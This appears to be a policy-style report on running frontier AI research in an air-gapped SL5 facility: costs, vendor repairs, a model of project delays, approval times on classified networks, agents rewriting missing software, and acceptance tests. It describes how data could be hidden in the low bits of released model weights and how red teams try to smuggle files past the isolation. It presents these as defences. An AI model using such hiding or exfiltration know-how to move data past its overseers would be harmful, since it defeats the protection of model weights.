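A developer can usually rent cloud capacity for busy periods, but in a sealed network it has to own enough accelerators for peak demand or let experiments queue. If demand averages 1,000 accelerators and peaks at 1,500, owning 1,500 makes each hour used cost 50% more. Automated research reduces this problem because agents can run low-priority experiments when demand is low. Work that doesn't need secrecy can still run on a connected cluster.

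Hardware vendors often diagnose faults remotely, but in a sealed facility a technician has to come in person. Thiergart and colleagues apply their escort rule to vendors too, and someone has to log everything the technician does. If two cleared employees accompany every technician and the site has 50 four-hour repairs a week, escorting takes the equivalent of ten full-time employees. Training the facility's own staff to do routine repairs and keeping spare parts on site would reduce this work. For difficult faults, the vendor's engineers may want log files, which would have to pass the same review as any other outgoing material.

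Some repairs depend on the vendor, however skilled the staff are. Under the SL5 draft, accelerators in a weight enclave accept only *firmware* (the software built into a chip) that the manufacturer has signed. The facility therefore can't write its own fix, although the manufacturer's fix can arrive as an ordinary inbound file. The facility couldn't allow an emergency login in the meantime, because at its top security level RAND puts security ahead of keeping systems running, with no exceptions during an outage.

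Staff who work elsewhere need a secured office connected to the sealed network, or they have to travel to the main site. RAND limits remote work to approved fixed locations at its fourth security level and bans it for protected research methods at the fifth. Its measures for the fifth level also include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Colleagues in two secured offices could send each other text over the encrypted link but couldn't hold a video call, because the SL5 draft bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing in protected areas.

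Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish consider secured rooms for outside auditors who need access to a model's weights. They identify two main drawbacks, maintenance and inconvenience, and ask, without answering, whether the inconvenience changes productivity by 20%, a factor of two or a factor of ten. They also suggest a less strict option, a stripped-down laptop with no USB ports or printer that shows only a window onto the company's research system. But this laptop needs a network connection, so it fits an air-gapped facility only if it stays inside one of the secured offices.

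Agents can reduce the inconvenience by watching training runs overnight, as they already commonly do at OpenAI. Someone still has to be on site or within driving distance in case a machine needs human attention.

Finished work can leave on reviewed disks. A reviewer can read all of a ten-page paper but not all of a model's weights. A small model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight. Changing the last bit of each weight would barely affect the model's behaviour, and those bits could hide 875 MB of other data. That is far too little space for a frontier model's weights but enough for a library of research notes. Staff can overwrite those bits with random values just before release, then test the model again. The SL5 draft also calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations on protected models, at least one of them with the highest clearance.

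Selling access to a model requires a network connection, but only to the machines that hold the released copy. The air gap no longer protects this copy, which may make the developer reluctant to release its best model. The other needs can all be met without a connection to the sealed research network.

### A model of the delay

Suppose a project has 40 steps, each taking half a day and depending on the one before. Without interruptions it takes 20 days. If a share *p* of the steps have to wait for a missing item, and the average wait is *w* days, the project takes 40 × *p* × *w* days longer on average.

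If 2% of steps wait three days each, the project takes 2.4 days (12%) longer. If 10% wait 14 days each, it takes 56 days (280%) longer.

Individual projects vary widely around the average. At the 2% rate, about 45% of projects never wait, and the rest each lose at least three days. At the 10% rate, fewer than 2% of projects avoid waiting.

Faster agents suffer more, because the length of a wait doesn't depend on how quickly they work. The table compares half-day steps with half-hour steps, about the length of one experiment in the study by Chen and colleagues:

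| Steps that wait | Length of each wait | Average delay | Total with half-day steps | Total with half-hour steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | None | 20 days | 20 hours |
| 2% | 3 days | 2.4 days | 22.4 days | 3.2 days |
| 2% | 14 days | 11.2 days | 31.2 days | 12 days |
| 10% | 3 days | 12 days | 32 days | 12.8 days |
| 10% | 14 days | 56 days | 76 days | 56.8 days |

A delay that lengthens the slower project by 12% makes the faster one take almost four times as long. Short waits also add up if they happen at every step. In a weight enclave, where all code needs testing and a signature, a one-hour approval before each step would lengthen a project with half-day steps by 8% and one with half-hour steps by 200%.

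Nobody has published values of *p* and *w* for AI research in a sealed network. The nearest figure comes from *DoGBench*, where agents sought outside evidence they needed in 1.5% of offline runs, but that is a rate per run, not per step. With weekly deliveries, an item that an agent requests at a random moment takes three and a half days to arrive on average, plus screening time. A brand-new package takes longer if it has to be quarantined.

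Copying more than anyone has asked for reduces *p*, and more frequent deliveries reduce *w*. Agents can also shorten the delay by requesting items earlier. At the 10% rate, a project needs four missing items on average. If the agent identifies all four on the first day, they can arrive together, and the delay falls from 56 days to 14 at most. An agent could identify them by writing the code for the whole project first and testing it on a tiny model.

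Running many projects in parallel keeps the accelerators busy while some agents wait. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the number of projects in progress equals the completion rate times the duration of each project. A lab that wants to finish five projects a day therefore needs 100 under way if each takes 20 days and 380 if each takes 76. A waiting project uses no accelerators, so the same hardware can finish five projects a day in both cases, as long as the lab has enough good ideas to keep 380 projects under way.

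But each project still takes 76 days. If a new training method needs three projects in a row before developers can use it in a frontier model, the sequence takes 228 days instead of 60. Running more projects at once doesn't shorten the sequence, because each project needs the result of the one before. The delay therefore most hurts research in which each discovery builds on the last, which is also where automated research might speed up progress most.

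### Approval times on classified networks

Little evidence has been published on waiting times for classified networks, though these networks should be a good source of real figures. American military software needs an *Authorization to Operate* (ATO), a formal decision to accept the risk of using a system. For *Outpaced*, a CSET policy brief, Carroll (2026) searched public and internal government records for benchmark approval times and found none, either for the whole process or for any stage. Published estimates vary widely because they use different start and end points.

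Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in April 2025 the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, described approval as taking months or years and promised a faster process that uses AI tools. The magazine puts the Air Force's own approvals at weeks or months. The one-way link at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory usually delivers a file in 10 to 15 minutes, so transfer adds little to the total delay if each item then needs an approval that takes months or years.

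A sealed AI lab wouldn't need an ATO for every package. An ATO covers a combination of people, procedures and technology used for one mission, so according to Carroll the same software needs another ATO when a different team uses it for something else. Granting an ATO is closer to approving a whole research network than to admitting one library. The lab could approve its mirror and screening process once, then let in any package that passes the checks.

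The lab could also accredit its own facilities, which would avoid the government's queue. The SL5 draft gives this job to the company's chief security officer or a site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An officer may find it hard to refuse accreditation when the company is racing a rival.

The military's experience suggests avoiding long approval delays. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who saw critical fixes for known problems go unused while they awaited approval. The brief recommends that approval by any military or intelligence authority normally count across the services, with exceptions for the most sensitive systems. A developer with several sealed sites could adopt the same rule so that staff don't screen the same package at every site.

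Ober makes a much more specific claim, that development speed typically drops by 80% to 90% when a secure boundary cuts a team off from public software. His paper is self-published and doesn't explain how he got the figure, so the figure is unverified. A drop that large, which would make a project take five to ten times as long, is possible. In the 40-step model with half-day steps, four-week waits would cause it if they held up between 7% and 16% of the steps. A facility that approves every library by hand might delay that many steps, but Ober expects a good internal mirror to restore most of the lost speed.

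### Whether agents can write what is missing

AI agents could avoid some waits by writing the missing software themselves. For example, a researcher might wait three days for a library that reads an unusual file format, while an agent could probably write a basic replacement in an hour if the format's documentation is already on the isolated network.

The best-known demonstration of how much code agents can produce is a port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July, Bun's creator Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many memory errors. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would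 have needed about a year.

He divided the work into loops in which one copy of Claude wrote code and at least two others checked it for faults. The agents finished a first draft in about two days, but none of it compiled, and they spent roughly 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Much of the remaining time went on Bun's tests, until they all passed on six platforms.

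Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the port. Willison (2026) found that his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained a version of Bun newer than any public release. This gives some outside support to Sumner's statement that Claude Code was already using the Rust version.

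The Bun port was easier than replacing missing software because the agents had the complete original to copy from. Agents in a sealed network can't translate a package if its source code isn't there, and if it is, staff can usually just compile it. The agents also had Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks and works whatever language Bun is written in. An agent replacing an absent library would probably lack its tests too, and would have to guess how the library behaves in unusual cases.

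People were also heavily involved. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude before it wrote any code. He then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong. Early on, they disrupted one another's work by running conflicting commands on shared files. Later the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The finished port had 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did, and the team has since fixed them all. The port still depends on large C and C++ libraries that the agents didn't replace, including the JavaScript engine.

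Even with those advantages, 11 days is only slightly shorter than a two-week wait for a delivery. Rewriting makes sense for small libraries, for software that the facility will never be able to bring in, and for components that it has but doesn't trust. The SL5 draft provides for custom development of critical components when the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and calls for organisations to keep the source code, build scripts and tests. A port like Bun's would work well for replacing an untrusted component, because the facility could compare it with the original.

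Agents can't write everything they need. A home-made version of a public benchmark would give scores that nobody could compare with published ones, and an agent can't invent the measurements in a scientific dataset. Mistakes in a replacement library may also go unnoticed, because software can run normally and still spoil an experiment, as the faster attention code does when it corrupts training on Gemma models.

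Even so, the saving could be large. In the worst case in the table, a project has four missing items on average. If agents can write two of them in half a day each but must wait 14 days for each of the other two, the delay falls from 56 days to 29. The project would still take more than twice as long as it would with an internet connection.

### The competitive objection

A developer that accepts these delays may fall behind one that doesn't. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report on weights, argues that American AI companies compete intensely, and that one that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if the other leaders don't. Companies also bear only part of the harm when somebody steals or tampers with their systems, so they have too little reason to protect those systems. Nevo concludes that the market won't solve this alone.

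Nevo proposes preparing for SL5 without necessarily adopting it. Developing the tools gives a company or government the option of using them later, and having that option doesn't itself slow AI progress. The SL5 Task Force has the same aim. Preparation has to start early, partly because, as Thiergart and colleagues note, chip makers have to include the security features before a design goes to manufacturing.

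Waiting could mean the protection arrives too late. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on the current path probably won't reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research.

Early planning costs much less than rebuilding a finished data centre, but it is still expensive. Nevo proposes small government pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones, followed by full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. A developer could keep much of this option open for far less by choosing land where it can build a shielded structure, keeping a complete offline mirror up to date and asking chip makers for the right features. It could use the mirror straight away to make experiments easier to repeat.

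The reply covers only the work of preparing for isolation, so the objection still applies once a developer starts working behind the air gap. Whether the developer should accept the delay depends on how large its lead is and how likely a theft is. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest rival and a theft would wipe out the lead. If research takes 12% longer on a sealed network, the developer loses about 1.3 months of progress in a year. Sealing the network is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a theft that year by more than about 21 percentage points. If research takes 280% longer, the developer loses almost nine months, which is more than its whole lead, and no reduction in the risk of theft would make up for that.

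This comparison assumes every project slows by the same amount, and it ignores the harm that stolen weights could do to everyone else. Including that harm strengthens the case for isolation, but mostly from the public's point of view. A government could therefore require all leading developers to adopt the same protection, a possibility Nevo mentions. That would remove a company's disadvantage against domestic competitors but not foreign ones.

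The calculation also shows how much the delay depends on the quality of the supply system. Isolation might delay a developer by a few weeks a year if the mirror is broad and deliveries are frequent, but a developer with a narrow mirror and slow approvals would probably lose its lead or start making exceptions to the rules.

### Acceptance tests

Before moving frontier weights into a sealed network, a developer can test whether the network is isolated and whether research can continue there. Three tests would cover most of what could go wrong, and the developer can run them first on a small cluster that holds only public models.

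The first checks for an indirect path to the outside. Staff trace every cable that crosses the boundary and list every machine inside, including package servers, clocks and the controls for cooling and power. They then ask the internal mirror for a package that exists on the public index but not inside. The mirror should return an error, and monitors outside the boundary should detect no traffic. A separate team with an ordinary employee's passwords should spend several weeks trying to get a harmless marked file out.

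Thiergart and colleagues require such tests but let each organisation decide how often to run them. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which American intelligence and military agencies attack strategically important AI systems, using physical intrusion and insider credentials as well as hacking. A private team is unlikely to match a state's methods, so a developer aiming for SL5 would need the government's help with these tests. Expert attackers can fail even when a path exists, so tracing the cables matters too.

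In the second test, staff rebuild the research system using only what is inside the air gap. They start with blank machines and install the operating system, drivers, packages, mirror, search index and an agent's model. The agent then repeats an experiment with a known result. The new and old scores should differ by no more than the scores of two ordinary runs would. People who didn't build the original system should do the work, because its builders may remember a setting that nobody wrote down. If they have to request any file, password or licence key from outside, the test fails. They then add the missing item to the stocks and start again.

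The third test is a month without outside supply. Deliveries and vendor visits stop, and staff shouldn't learn the date early enough to stock up. The staging area keeps collecting and screening updates, so the test can end early if an urgent security fix arrives. Agents continue their normal research and log each step they can't complete, the item they lacked and whether they found a replacement.

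The developer can use the log to measure *p* and replace the guesses in the delay model. A cluster the size of Los Alamos's Venado could run about 150 small experiments a day, or 4,500 in the month. If each experiment counts as one step and failures are independent, that is enough to measure a 2% rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Staff can estimate *w* separately by timing requests during a normal month.

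The developer should set the passing rate in advance, based on how much delay it can accept. If each step takes half a day and each blocked step waits three days, no more than 2% of steps can be blocked if the slowdown is to stay within 12%. For half-hour steps, the limit is below 0.1%, so a fast team of agents needs a much better-stocked mirror.

A month may be too short to expose a licence or security certificate that expires once a year. Staff can find those by running a copy of the system with its clock set 13 months ahead.
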